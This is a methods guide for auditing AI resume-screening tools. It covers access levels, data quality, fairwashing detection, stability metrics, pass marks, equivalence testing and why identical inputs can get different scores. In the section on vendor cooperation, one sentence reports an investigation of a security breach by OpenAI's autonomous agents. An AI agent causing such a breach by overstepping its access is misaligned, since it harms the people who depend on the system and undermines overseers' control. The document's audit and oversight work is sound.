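*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access opens up the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. The paper's main argument is that a system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors with only black-box access have to guess which ones matter and will miss rare failures. A test on 200 resumes might find no instability even though one unusual phrase lowers any score by forty points. An auditor with the weights can calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of the text and use that to search for such phrases.

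Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box access hides a system's components, so an auditor who finds a fault cannot easily trace it to the parser or the ranking model. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues suggest that vendors worried about leaks let auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on site under confidentiality agreements.

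In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call black-box access the minimum an audit needs. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor can establish how the deployed model behaves by querying it, but not by inspecting the data or procedure. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets and can be reused on another vendor's product or after a redesign. Cen and Alur accept that these tests do not reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, so their dispute with Casper and colleagues is mostly about how much to ask for beyond the minimum.

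In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used simulations to test how much each of these resources helps an auditor. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an automated auditor estimate the difference in each classifier's average predictions between two groups. With a reasonably large auditing model, increasing the number of queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In a second simulation, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final predictions detected this no better than chance, but access to internals improved detection considerably.

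Neither simulation measured stability, and the classifiers had only five inputs. But Goyal and colleagues explain the first result by noting that a gap between average outputs is visible in the outputs themselves, and so are the differences that repeat and input-change tests measure. An auditor planning those tests should probably negotiate for more queries before asking for the weights.

### What poor data does to an audit

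Many auditors get records instead of access to a working system. *Access Denied* simulated audits under three arrangements: group totals only, individual records with the model's predictions, and individual records without them, which forces the auditor to rebuild the model. It used two datasets, one of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and one of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. The researchers trained models on 70% of each dataset to predict reoffending in the first and public health coverage in the second, and audited them for racial disparities on the rest. They then degraded the audit data and checked how often the disparity estimates stayed within the range that the full data gave.

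- **Smaller samples:** Discarding 70% of the records left only 68% of estimates within the range. When the true disparity was small, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to bias against the wrong group, as did 25% of samples of 500.
- **Missing columns:** In the health data, removing just two or three of the least important predictors made the estimates unreliable.
- **Missing values:** Deleting 1% of the values in the five most important columns, for the disadvantaged group only, left 72% of estimates within the range. The figure was 25% when the auditor had to rebuild the model.
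- **Synthetic records:** Software-generated records that imitate real ones consistently understated disparities. One generator indicated equal treatment whatever the truth was.
- **Group totals with added noise:** These did well. With the full samples and a moderate level of privacy protection, every estimate stayed within the range.

The study covers group disparities, and its last result does not apply to stability testing. A stability test compares results for the same person, so totals are useless for it. They can stay the same while the people selected change, as in the earlier example of the hidden random draw. Missing columns, like those in the Barcelona records, probably matter at least as much for stability as for group disparities, because an auditor who submits incomplete records is testing inputs that the real system never receives.

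*Access Denied* also shows how auditors of public systems have obtained data. ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, with data from a public records request, and other researchers got immigration-detention data through court orders. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only group totals for a childcare-benefit fraud algorithm, yet its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

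### A vendor that shared its records

Private hiring vendors rarely share comparable data. The exception is pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed pymetrics records of about 3.4 million applicants, who submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

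Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The researchers then analysed each position separately, which they understood the US guidelines to require. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

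Pooling hides such gaps because they can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. As an invented illustration, suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. The tool recommends 80 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance job. Each group gets 110 recommendations from 200 applications, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1 overall but 0.5 in finance.

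The same can happen with stability. If a change of file format alters 2% of decisions across 50 equally large vacancies, it may have altered every decision in one vacancy and none in the rest. An auditor should therefore report results for each position or model as well as overall. However, small groups produce more false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where too few applicants had stated their race and applied a statistical correction for running many tests. Without the correction, the 82 positions would have been 136.

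The unit also matters when people repeat the findings. Stanford HAI's article says that 26% of Black *applicants* applied to the affected positions, but in the paper 26% is the share of *applications*, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.

Because the records followed people from one employer to another, the researchers could also identify people who failed everywhere they applied. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers had no separate measure of ability, so some of these people may have suited none of the jobs. But pymetrics also stores each person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad session can count against someone in every application during that period. A stability test that reruns the model on stored results tests the model, but not whether the person would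 play the same way again.

The researchers got pymetrics to rerun its software and score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants on 495 models, though only 939 applicants had usable results because of changes to the company's infrastructure. An auditor with this kind of help could also run a repeat test on real applicants by comparing the new scores with the original ones.

The contract is a useful model for other auditors. The company had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could remove only confidential information. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but the researchers would keep the right to publish. They also had to delete the data when the term ended and could not share it, which makes independent checking difficult. Such access depends on vendors' goodwill, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing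 data. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### Choosing the inputs

An auditor with a customer account has to supply the resumes. Past applicants' resumes best match the system's actual use, but those applicants did not agree to take part in an experiment. Volunteers can agree to take part, as they did for Rhea and colleagues, but they may differ from actual applicants. Invented resumes raise the fewest privacy problems and let the auditor control every detail. With them, the auditor can prove that a fault exists, but not how often it affects real people, whose resumes contain odd layouts and gaps that the auditor would not think to include.

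A reasonable compromise is to use volunteers' resumes for the main estimate and invented ones for rare cases. The volunteers should resemble the people the employer scores. An auditor can learn little about a system that screens warehouse staff from the resumes of computer science graduates. If every resume scores far above the cut-off, hardly any decisions will change, even if the scores are very unstable.

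Privacy International used the real CVs of two staff members, one for a legal post and one for a technical post. It submitted each CV to ten identical vacancies and ten times to a single vacancy. This is enough to show whether identical applications can get different scores, but a sample of two people is too small to show how common that is among applicants.

### Consent, terms of service and legal risk

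Volunteers need to know which companies will receive their data, how long those companies may keep it and whether they can withdraw it. They should also know that a vendor might reuse their results from the audit, such as game scores, when they apply for a real job. Universities require an ethics committee to review such plans, and the pymetrics study went through both ethics review and a data risk assessment. Auditors outside universities can ask an external committee to review theirs.

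Vendors sometimes cite privacy law as a reason to hand over very little data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary, but *Access Denied* points out that it also requires the data to be adequate for the purpose. An auditor can use the sample-size results above to argue for more data.

Before opening an account, the auditor should check whether the terms of service ban automated queries, false identities, test applications or publishing results. A vendor can sue an auditor who breaks the terms, or close the account. The law differs between countries, so the auditor needs a lawyer's advice before the first query. *Access Denied* reports that corporate pressure ended an investigation of Instagram by the research group AlgorithmWatch. Privacy International reduced its risk by registering under its own name, and avoided wasting real recruiters' time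 by posting its own vacancies.

### If the vendor notices, or offers to help

Using a real name makes the audit easier to detect, and a vendor that detects it could give that account a better-behaved version of the software. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with a single source cannot catch this if the altered answers meet the standard, because they look just like honest ones. The remedy is to compare the answers with a second source that the vendor does not control. In a simulation, checking 127 of 750 queries this way exposed the manipulation 70% of the time.

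In a hiring audit, the second source could be an ordinary customer who agrees to submit some of the same resumes. The auditor should first measure how much scores vary between identical submissions, because normal variation could otherwise look like deception. If the vendor contacts the auditor during the audit, the auditor should save everything collected so far, note the date and analyse later results separately.

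An offer of help is often worth accepting because it may give the auditor logs, documents and the chance to test retrained models. The ICO has audited developers of recruitment software with their consent, examining areas such as training data, accuracy and human review. How useful the help is depends on the terms. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation of a security breach by OpenAI's autonomous agents, in which three researchers had six days at the company's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An auditor offered similar terms may learn more by keeping the customer account instead.

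Even if the vendor does not cooperate, the auditor should show it the findings before publication and give it a chance to correct them. When Privacy International did this, Talenteria (2026) replied that its software supports recruiters and does not replace them. It also said that paying customers usually receive guidance missing from the free trial, and that recruiters could now override the software's match scores, which they could not do during the test. An auditor should publish the vendor's reply with the results and, where possible, rerun the affected tests on the current version.

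## Choosing stability metrics and pass marks

A stability test produces one column of scores for the controls and another for the treatments. Before running the test, the auditor chooses a metric to summarise how far the columns differ and sets a pass mark. Different metrics can give opposite results on the same data, so the choice of metric can determine whether the system passes.

Suppose five applicants score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90 when they upload their resumes as plain text, and uploading a PDF adds ten points to each score. The employer interviews everyone who scores 65 or more.

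| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman and Kendall correlation | Whether people keep their order | 1.0 |
| Intraclass correlation (consistency) | Whether people keep their order and the gaps between them | 1.0 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | Whether people keep the same scores | 0.94 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Whether scores generally move up or down | *p* = 0.0625 |
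| L1 distance | How far scores move | 10 points per person |
| Flip rate | How many decisions change | 1 in 5 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far decisions agree beyond chance | 0.62 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same, for any number of runs | 0.64 |

The applicants stay in the same order, and the usual test shows no significant shift. But the applicant who scored 60 gets an interview only if they upload a PDF.

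### Order and agreement

Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares each person's rank in the two columns. If *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks, *n* is the number of people and no scores tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Nobody's rank changes in the example, so every *d* is 0 and ρ is 1. Kendall's correlation, τ, compares people two at a time. It takes the number of pairs that keep their order (*C*), subtracts the number that reverse it (*D*), and divides by the number of pairs:

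τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Kendall's version is easier to explain to an employer. Without ties, a τ of 0.8 means that one pair in ten swaps places.

Neither correlation shows where in the ranking the swaps happen. If the employer interviews three people, a swap between third and fourth place changes who gets an interview, but one between 80th and 81st does not. Both correlations also ignore a shift that changes every score equally, which is harmless only if it applies to every applicant. If one file format adds 10 points and only some applicants use it, someone who would have scored 80 ties with someone who scored 90. Rhea and colleagues therefore test for a general shift whenever users can compare scores across the facet.

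The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, discuss several versions, two of which are useful here:

ICC (consistency) = *V*(people) / (*V*(people) + *V*(noise))

ICC (absolute agreement) = *V*(people) / (*V*(people) + *V*(shift) + *V*(noise))

Each *V* is a variance. In the example, the variance between people is 820, the variance due to the shift is 50, and there is no noise. The consistency version is therefore 1.0 and the agreement version is 820/870, or 0.94. Liljequist and colleagues treat a gap between the two versions as a sign of systematic shift, and recommend reporting both when they differ. The gap can be small even when the shift matters. Here the applicants' scores vary so widely that a ten-point shift hardly affects the ratio.

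### Direction and size

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks for a general shift. The auditor subtracts each control score from its treatment score, drops any zeros and ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs. The test statistic is

*W* = the smaller of (sum of ranks of the rises) and (sum of ranks of the falls)

A small *W* means the changes go mostly one way. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if rises and falls were equally likely. Five differences can have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of rises and falls, and only two of these, all up and all down, are as lopsided as the example. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625. This is the lowest *p*-value possible with five people, however large the shift, so a test on five people can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. With six people, the minimum is 2/64, or about 0.03.

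Auditors should check which method their software uses for small samples. Some programs switch to an approximation when differences are tied, as all five are here, and the approximation gives a p-value of about 0.025. The same data would then count as a significant shift.

Even with a large sample, the test can miss serious instability. If half the applicants gain 30 points and half lose 30, the changes cancel out and the test detects no overall shift. It also does not measure the size of a shift.

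L1 distance does measure size. It adds up the changes without regard to their direction:

L1 = Σ|treatment score − control score|

The total in the example is 50 points, or 10 per person. If a product gives each person several scores, the auditor can add up the changes across all of them. L1 distance depends on the scale, since ten points means something different on a scale of 0 to 10 than on one of 0 to 100. A change from 90 to 100 also adds the same amount as a change from 60 to 70, although only the second affects whether someone gets an interview.

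### Changed decisions

The flip rate counts decisions directly:

flip rate = people whose decision changes / people tested

In the example, it would be zero if the employer interviewed the top two applicants instead of using a cut-off.

A score can also change a lot without changing any decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested language models on resumes with qualifications removed. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the resume lost three required qualifications, but the model still recommended shortlisting the applicant every time. That score should have fallen, because the qualifications were relevant. If a change of file format had the same effect, the flip rate would be zero and the auditor would need L1 distance to detect the change. Roy and colleagues also found that the cut-off score that best matched each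 model's own yes-or-no recommendations ranged from 53 to 73, so an auditor can't borrow a cut-off from another product and should use the employer's real one.

Published flip rates are often not comparable. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) submits each case ten times and counts how many of the repeats differ from the first result. On that measure, a system that decided by fair coin toss would have a flip rate of about 50%. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* uses pairs of applicants and counts how often the software changes which one it rates higher.

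The same paper points out that a flip is not necessarily an error, since the new decision may be correct. A low flip rate is also not evidence of quality. A simple keyword-matching program in the study changed only 4% of its pairwise decisions, partly because the altered resumes kept most of the keywords, but it gave the stronger applicant the higher score in only 49% of pairs.

When few people pass, most decisions agree by default. Suppose that 100 people apply and five pass in each version, but only two pass in both. Six decisions change, so the flip rate is a modest 6%. But three of the five people who passed with plain text would have failed with a PDF. Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

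κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Two unrelated procedures that each passed 5% of applicants would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). The observed agreement is 94%, so κ is 0.035/0.095, or 0.37. If half the applicants had passed in each version, the same flip rate would have given a κ of 0.88. The auditor therefore cannot compare κ between employers with different pass rates, and should report it beside the counts.

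Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of runs and tolerates missing results. It can also give more weight to larger changes, so that moving from red to green counts for more than moving from red to amber. Like kappa, it depends on how common each category is, and it is undefined if every output is the same.

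### The 0.90 and 0.95 standards

The best-known pass marks for reliability come from the psychometricians Jum Nunnally and Ira Bernstein. Rhea and colleagues report that Nunnally and Bernstein considered 0.80 appropriate for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, Nunnally and Bernstein called 0.90 the "bare minimum" and 0.95 the "desirable standard".

The reason for such high numbers is that a reliability of 0.90 leaves a lot of noise. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, gives the formula for the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is the typical size of the error in one person's score:

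SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

At a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is almost a third of the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. If the SD is 15.8 points, the SEM is 5 points. Two scores for the same person then have to differ by about 14 points (1.96 × √2 × 5) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off passes half of the applicants, a correlation of *r* between control and treatment implies a flip rate of arccos(*r*)/π, which is 14% at 0.90 and 10% at 0.95. If only the top tenth pass, a correlation of 0.95 implies that about 4% of all decisions change, but about 22% of the people who pass in one version fail in the other. A vendor can therefore meet the desirable standard even if its product gives about a fifth of interview places to different people when the file format changes.

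Psychometricians do not treat these numbers as fixed rules. *Rejoinder*, a paper on the future of reliability, says that minimum standards are vague and vary widely between authors. *A standard for test reliability in group research* argues that a general standard may be impossible because the cost of improving reliability varies between fields.

Some standards are much more lenient, such as one cited by Matheson under which a test-retest reliability between 0.4 and 0.75 is good. It was meant for questionnaires, where a person's answers may differ because the person has changed. That reason for leniency doesn't apply when software scores the same file twice, since the file has not changed. Leniency is more reasonable when the auditor compares scores for resumes that the same people wrote a year apart.

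### Reliability depends on who is in the sample

A more serious objection to a fixed pass mark is that reliability also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Suppose that the error in a score has an SD of 5 points. If the true scores have an SD of 15,

reliability = 15² / (15² + 5²) = 225/250 = 0.90

If the people are more alike and their true scores have an SD of 10,

reliability = 10² / (10² + 5²) = 100/125 = 0.80

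The software makes errors of the same size in both cases, but meets the 0.90 minimum in only one. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. An auditor could make a product pass by recruiting a mixture of school leavers and senior managers.

Matheson gives a real example from brain imaging. A measure of serotonin receptors had a reliability of only 0.32 among the people in a test-retest study. A later study covered a wide range of ages, and its measurements had an SD 3.2 times as large. Assuming the same measurement error, he calculated a reliability of 0.93 for the later study.

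The lower figure is not a mistake. When applicants are more alike, the same error really does reorder more of them. The correlation describes the software together with a particular pool of people, so the auditor needs a sample whose scores vary about as much as those of the employer's applicants. If that is impossible, the auditor can report the SEM in points and estimate the reliability for the real pool with Matheson's method:

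reliability in the new pool = 1 − SEM² / SD²(new pool)

With an SEM of 5 and applicants whose observed scores have an SD of 11.2, this gives 0.80. The estimate assumes that errors are equally large in both pools and at every score level. It would be wrong for software that scores graduates' resumes consistently but scores resumes with long career histories inconsistently.

### Why "no significant difference" does not prove stability

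A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that nothing has changed. A *p*-value above 0.05 means that the evidence is weak. This can happen because the scores are stable or because the auditor tested too few people. In the five-person example, the *p*-value is above 0.05 even though every score rises by ten points.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a count from one psychology journal in which about 38% of articles with non-significant results concluded that there was no effect. Rhea and colleagues' criteria have a similar weakness. They counted a system as locationally stable on a facet if the Wilcoxon test found no significant shift, so a smaller study would have made the products look more stable. They also required a correlation of at least 0.90, which guards against reordering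 but not against a shift.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a bound, Δ, below which a shift is too small to matter, and then tries to rule out anything larger. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend a procedure of two one-sided tests. For paired scores with an average change of *M*, the auditor calculates

*t*(lower) = (*M* + Δ) / (SD of changes / √*n*)

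*t*(upper) = (*M* − Δ) / (SD of changes / √*n*)

The scores are equivalent for practical purposes if two one-sided tests rule out both an average fall larger than Δ and an average rise larger than Δ. To apply the same rule more simply at the 5% level, the auditor can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average change and check whether all of it lies between −Δ and +Δ.

Suppose an auditor accepts an average shift of up to three points, and PDFs raise scores by two points on average, with an SD of 6 for the changes. With ten resumes, the ordinary *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.32. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 5.5, so the true shift could easily exceed three points, and the result is inconclusive. With 200 resumes and the same average and SD, the interval runs from 1.3 to 2.7. The shift is now statistically significant, but also demonstrably smaller than three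 points. An auditor who failed systems for any statistically significant shift would therefore pass this one with ten resumes and fail it with 200, even though only the larger sample shows that the shift is acceptable.

This test covers only the average. An SD of 6 means many individual scores moved by more than three points, so the auditor also needs a limit on changed decisions.

The same logic works for other metrics. To show that a correlation exceeds 0.90, the auditor checks that the lower end of its confidence interval does. Following Lakens, the auditor converts the correlation with Fisher's transformation,

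*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

and converts the ends of the interval back. An observed correlation of 0.93 among 90 people has a 90% interval that starts just above 0.90, so it passes. Among 33 people, the interval starts at about 0.88, so it does not. The formula is for ordinary correlations and only approximate for Spearman's.

### How many people to test

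The required sample depends on how small a change the auditor wants to rule out. From the formulas in Lakens, an equivalence test on paired scores that has an 80% chance of success when there is no real shift needs about

*n* = 8.6 × (SD of changes / Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 6 and a bound of 3 points, the auditor needs about 35 resumes. Halving the bound to 1.5 points quadruples the number to about 137. The auditor needs more if the software does shift scores slightly.

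Flip rates usually need larger samples. Even if no decisions change, an auditor needs 149 resumes to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. The earlier file-format example used 200 resumes and a limit of 2%. If the limit applies to the rate in the sample, the system can flip up to four decisions and pass. If it applies to the upper end of the confidence interval, a single flip fails the system, because the interval then reaches about 2.35%. With 500 resumes, the system could pass this stricter version with up to four flips. The auditor should state in advance which version applies.

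### Correcting for many tests

An audit that covers several facets and several scores involves many significance tests, and some will show a shift by chance. Corrections for multiple testing make it harder for any one result to count as significant.

Suppose that four tests give *p*-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, so each *p*-value has to be below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Only the first is. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold:

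threshold = (rank / number of tests) × 0.05

| *p*-value | Bonferroni threshold | Significant? | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 0.03 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0375 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0500 | No |

The auditor finds the largest *p*-value that meets its threshold and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, while Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

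The stricter correction favours the vendor in a stability audit that treats every significant shift as a fault, although it is the cautious choice in most research. Here it flags one facet as unstable instead of three. Adding tests can also favour the vendor. If the auditor added 16 facets on which the software was perfectly stable, none of the original results would remain significant under either correction. The auditor should therefore list the tests before running them and correct for that list. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies its corrections across every comparison, not just those the user might want to report.

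Equivalence tests remove this perverse incentive, because a stricter threshold makes it harder for the system to pass. They may not need a correction if the auditor calls the system stable only when it passes on every facet. A system that is unstable on one facet then has at most a 5% chance of passing that facet's test, and therefore of passing overall. A correction is necessary if the auditor certifies facets or groups one by one, because each certificate is another chance to certify something unstable.

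Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend a stricter standard for certifying a group than for flagging one, because they consider a wrong certificate worse than a wrong flag. They issue certificates with 95% confidence that all of them hold at once, but allow some of their flags to be false alarms. When they examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, for 58 groups defined by race, sex and age, they limited the expected share of false flags to 10%.

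### Subgroups and repeated measurements

Overall figures can hide instability in a single vacancy or a subgroup of applicants. An auditor should name the subgroups in advance and report each one's flip rate with its confidence interval. Small groups rarely provide enough evidence for a pass. Even if none of the decisions about 20 people change, the true flip rate could be almost 14%.

Range restriction can make subgroup correlations misleading. A group whose members have similar scores will have a lower correlation even if the software makes errors of the same size for everyone. Comparing the standard error of measurement (SEM) between groups shows whether the software is noisier for one of them.

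Auditors often use the bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals for these metrics. They draw a new sample of the same size from the people tested, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the metric. They repeat this thousands of times and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

The ordinary bootstrap assumes that observations are independent, which they are not if each person contributes several. Forty people with five altered resumes each give 200 comparisons, but an unusual layout may affect all five of that person's comparisons. Resampling whole people, each with all of their comparisons, solves this. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, 1,200 comparisons came in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider but did not change the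 ranking of the models.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a formula that helps with planning:

design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × ICC

The ICC measures how similar results are within a cluster. If it is 0.3 for the 40 people above, the design effect is 2.2, and the 200 comparisons give about as much information as 91 independent ones. Testing more people is usually better than testing more versions of each person's resume.

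A small number of clusters provides weak evidence. The study of resume presentation mentioned above drew whole occupations as clusters but had only 17, and the paper describes the resulting intervals as pilot-scale evidence.

### Missing outputs

Sometimes the software returns no score. A correlation requires both scores for each person, so the simplest option is to drop anyone who is missing one, but this can remove the cases that matter. Rhea and colleagues excluded inputs for which one product returned no profile, and acknowledged that this may have biased their results.

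Suppose an auditor tests 200 resumes and the software cannot read 20 of the PDFs. Among the other 180, two decisions change, for a flip rate of 1.1%. But 12 of the 20 unreadable resumes passed when submitted as plain text. If the employer never looks at an application without a score, those 12 people lose their interviews, and the flip rate is 14/200, or 7%. If a recruiter reads unscored applications, the lower figure may be closer to the truth. The auditor has to find out from the map of decision points what happens to unscored applications.

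A refusal to decide can also be better than a wrong decision. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) counts unjustified abstentions separately from unjustified selections and argues that abstaining is preferable when the stakes are high. Reporting missing outputs as their own category, beside the flip rate, lets readers make that distinction.

### Setting the pass mark

No single pass mark is right for every use, so the auditor should start from the consequences of a wrong decision. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing equivalence bounds on the consequences of acting on the result. As a fallback for researchers who have no such basis, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This is a poor choice for an audit because the auditor with the smallest budget would set the most lenient pass mark.

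Suppose an employer expects 5,000 applicants a year. The employer and the applicants' representatives agree that file format should decide the outcome for no more than 50 of them, because each could lose a job over it. That gives a maximum flip rate of 1%. If about 0.5% of applicants fall within each one-point band near the cut-off, shifting every score by two points would move 1% of applicants across it, so the equivalence bound for the average shift can be no wider than two points. The bound has to be tighter if applicants crowd around the cut-off, which *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* predicts will happen when employers screen very large numbers.

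Standards from examinations are a poor guide to these limits. *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions* treats 0.80 as the desired consistency of pass-or-fail decisions on an examination for doctors, which allows one result in five to differ between equivalent forms of the test. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the forms contain different tasks, but that reason does not apply to two files with the same text.

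A pass mark also has to be achievable. If submitting the identical file twice changes 3% of decisions, a limit of 1% for changes of format will fail the system even if format has no effect. The auditor should measure this noise floor first and report it as a separate problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, which compares two samples from the same model. Because there is no true difference between them, an apparent difference would point to a fault in the method.

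Any system with noise will have some flips near the cut-off. In an exam simulation in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, candidates slightly below the passing standard still got the wrong result 9% of the time on a 300-question test. Moving the cut-off to a score few applicants are near would reduce flips. But as *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* explains, a higher passing score means fewer unqualified people pass and more qualified people fail. It is usually better to have a recruiter read every application within a few points of the cut-off, without seeing the score.

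The auditor then writes down the metric, the pass mark, the sample size, the subgroups, the correction for multiple tests and the treatment of missing outputs. Before submitting the first resume, the auditor gives a dated copy of this plan to someone outside the audit. The plan should allow for three results. The system passes if the whole confidence interval meets the pass mark and fails if the whole interval misses it. If the interval includes the pass mark, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs to test more people. A vendor must not describe an inconclusive result as a pass.

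## Testing whether the same input gets the same result

Once the plan is fixed, the auditor first submits the same resumes several times, unchanged. The variation in the results is the noise floor. Every later test compares a control with a treatment, and without the noise floor the auditor cannot tell whether a difference came from the treatment or would have appeared anyway. In the earlier file-format example, changing the format moved 8% of applicants across the cut-off and resubmitting identical files moved none, so the auditor could attribute the difference to the format. If resubmitting identical files had also moved 8%, the test would have given no evidence that format mattered.

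The noise floor also determines how many resumes the later tests need. If scores vary from run to run with an SD of 0.5 points, the difference between two scores for one resume has an SD of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71 points, even if the treatment has no effect. The earlier formula for equivalence tests then gives about 108 resumes to rule out an average shift of more than 0.2 points, or 27 if the run-to-run SD is 0.25 points.

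### Why identical inputs get different scores

A formula gives the same answer every time it receives the same numbers, though the parser that supplies those numbers may be inconsistent. Much recruitment software now relies on large language models, which write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives "6" a probability of 55% and "7" a probability of 45%, the applicant gets a score of 7 almost half the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the applicant should always get a 6.

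Some variation remains even at a temperature of 0, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition affects the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch changes how the server splits up its sums. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that calls varying server load the primary reason nearly all hosted language models give different results for the same input. An applicant's score can therefore depend on how many other people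 are using the server at the time.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured how load affected a model running on its own server with software designed to cancel out batch effects. When the server was otherwise idle, 1.3% of rankings differed between repeated runs, compared with 10.8% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. The result comes from one model on one machine, but it shows that testing on an idle server can make a product look more stable than it will be under heavy load.

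Vendors also update their products, often without telling customers. They may replace the language model, rewrite the instructions they send to it or install a new parser. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) had three OpenAI models judge the same resumes, and the models' final judgments differed for 39% of the resumes. GPT-5.1 gave higher average scores than its successor, GPT-5.2, so an employer that kept the same cut-off score after upgrading might have rejected more people.

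Finally, the software may store earlier queries. It might recognise a returning applicant and show her saved score, which looks like perfect stability although it has scored her only once. It might also keep previous applicants in the same conversation with the model, so that each score depends on who came before. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, prevented this carry-over between exam answers by sending each one to the model in a separate request. When software compares applicants side by side, the other resumes and their order are part of the input. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second.

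### Telling the causes apart

An auditor can separate these causes by submitting the same set of resumes several times within an hour, again the next day and again a month later.

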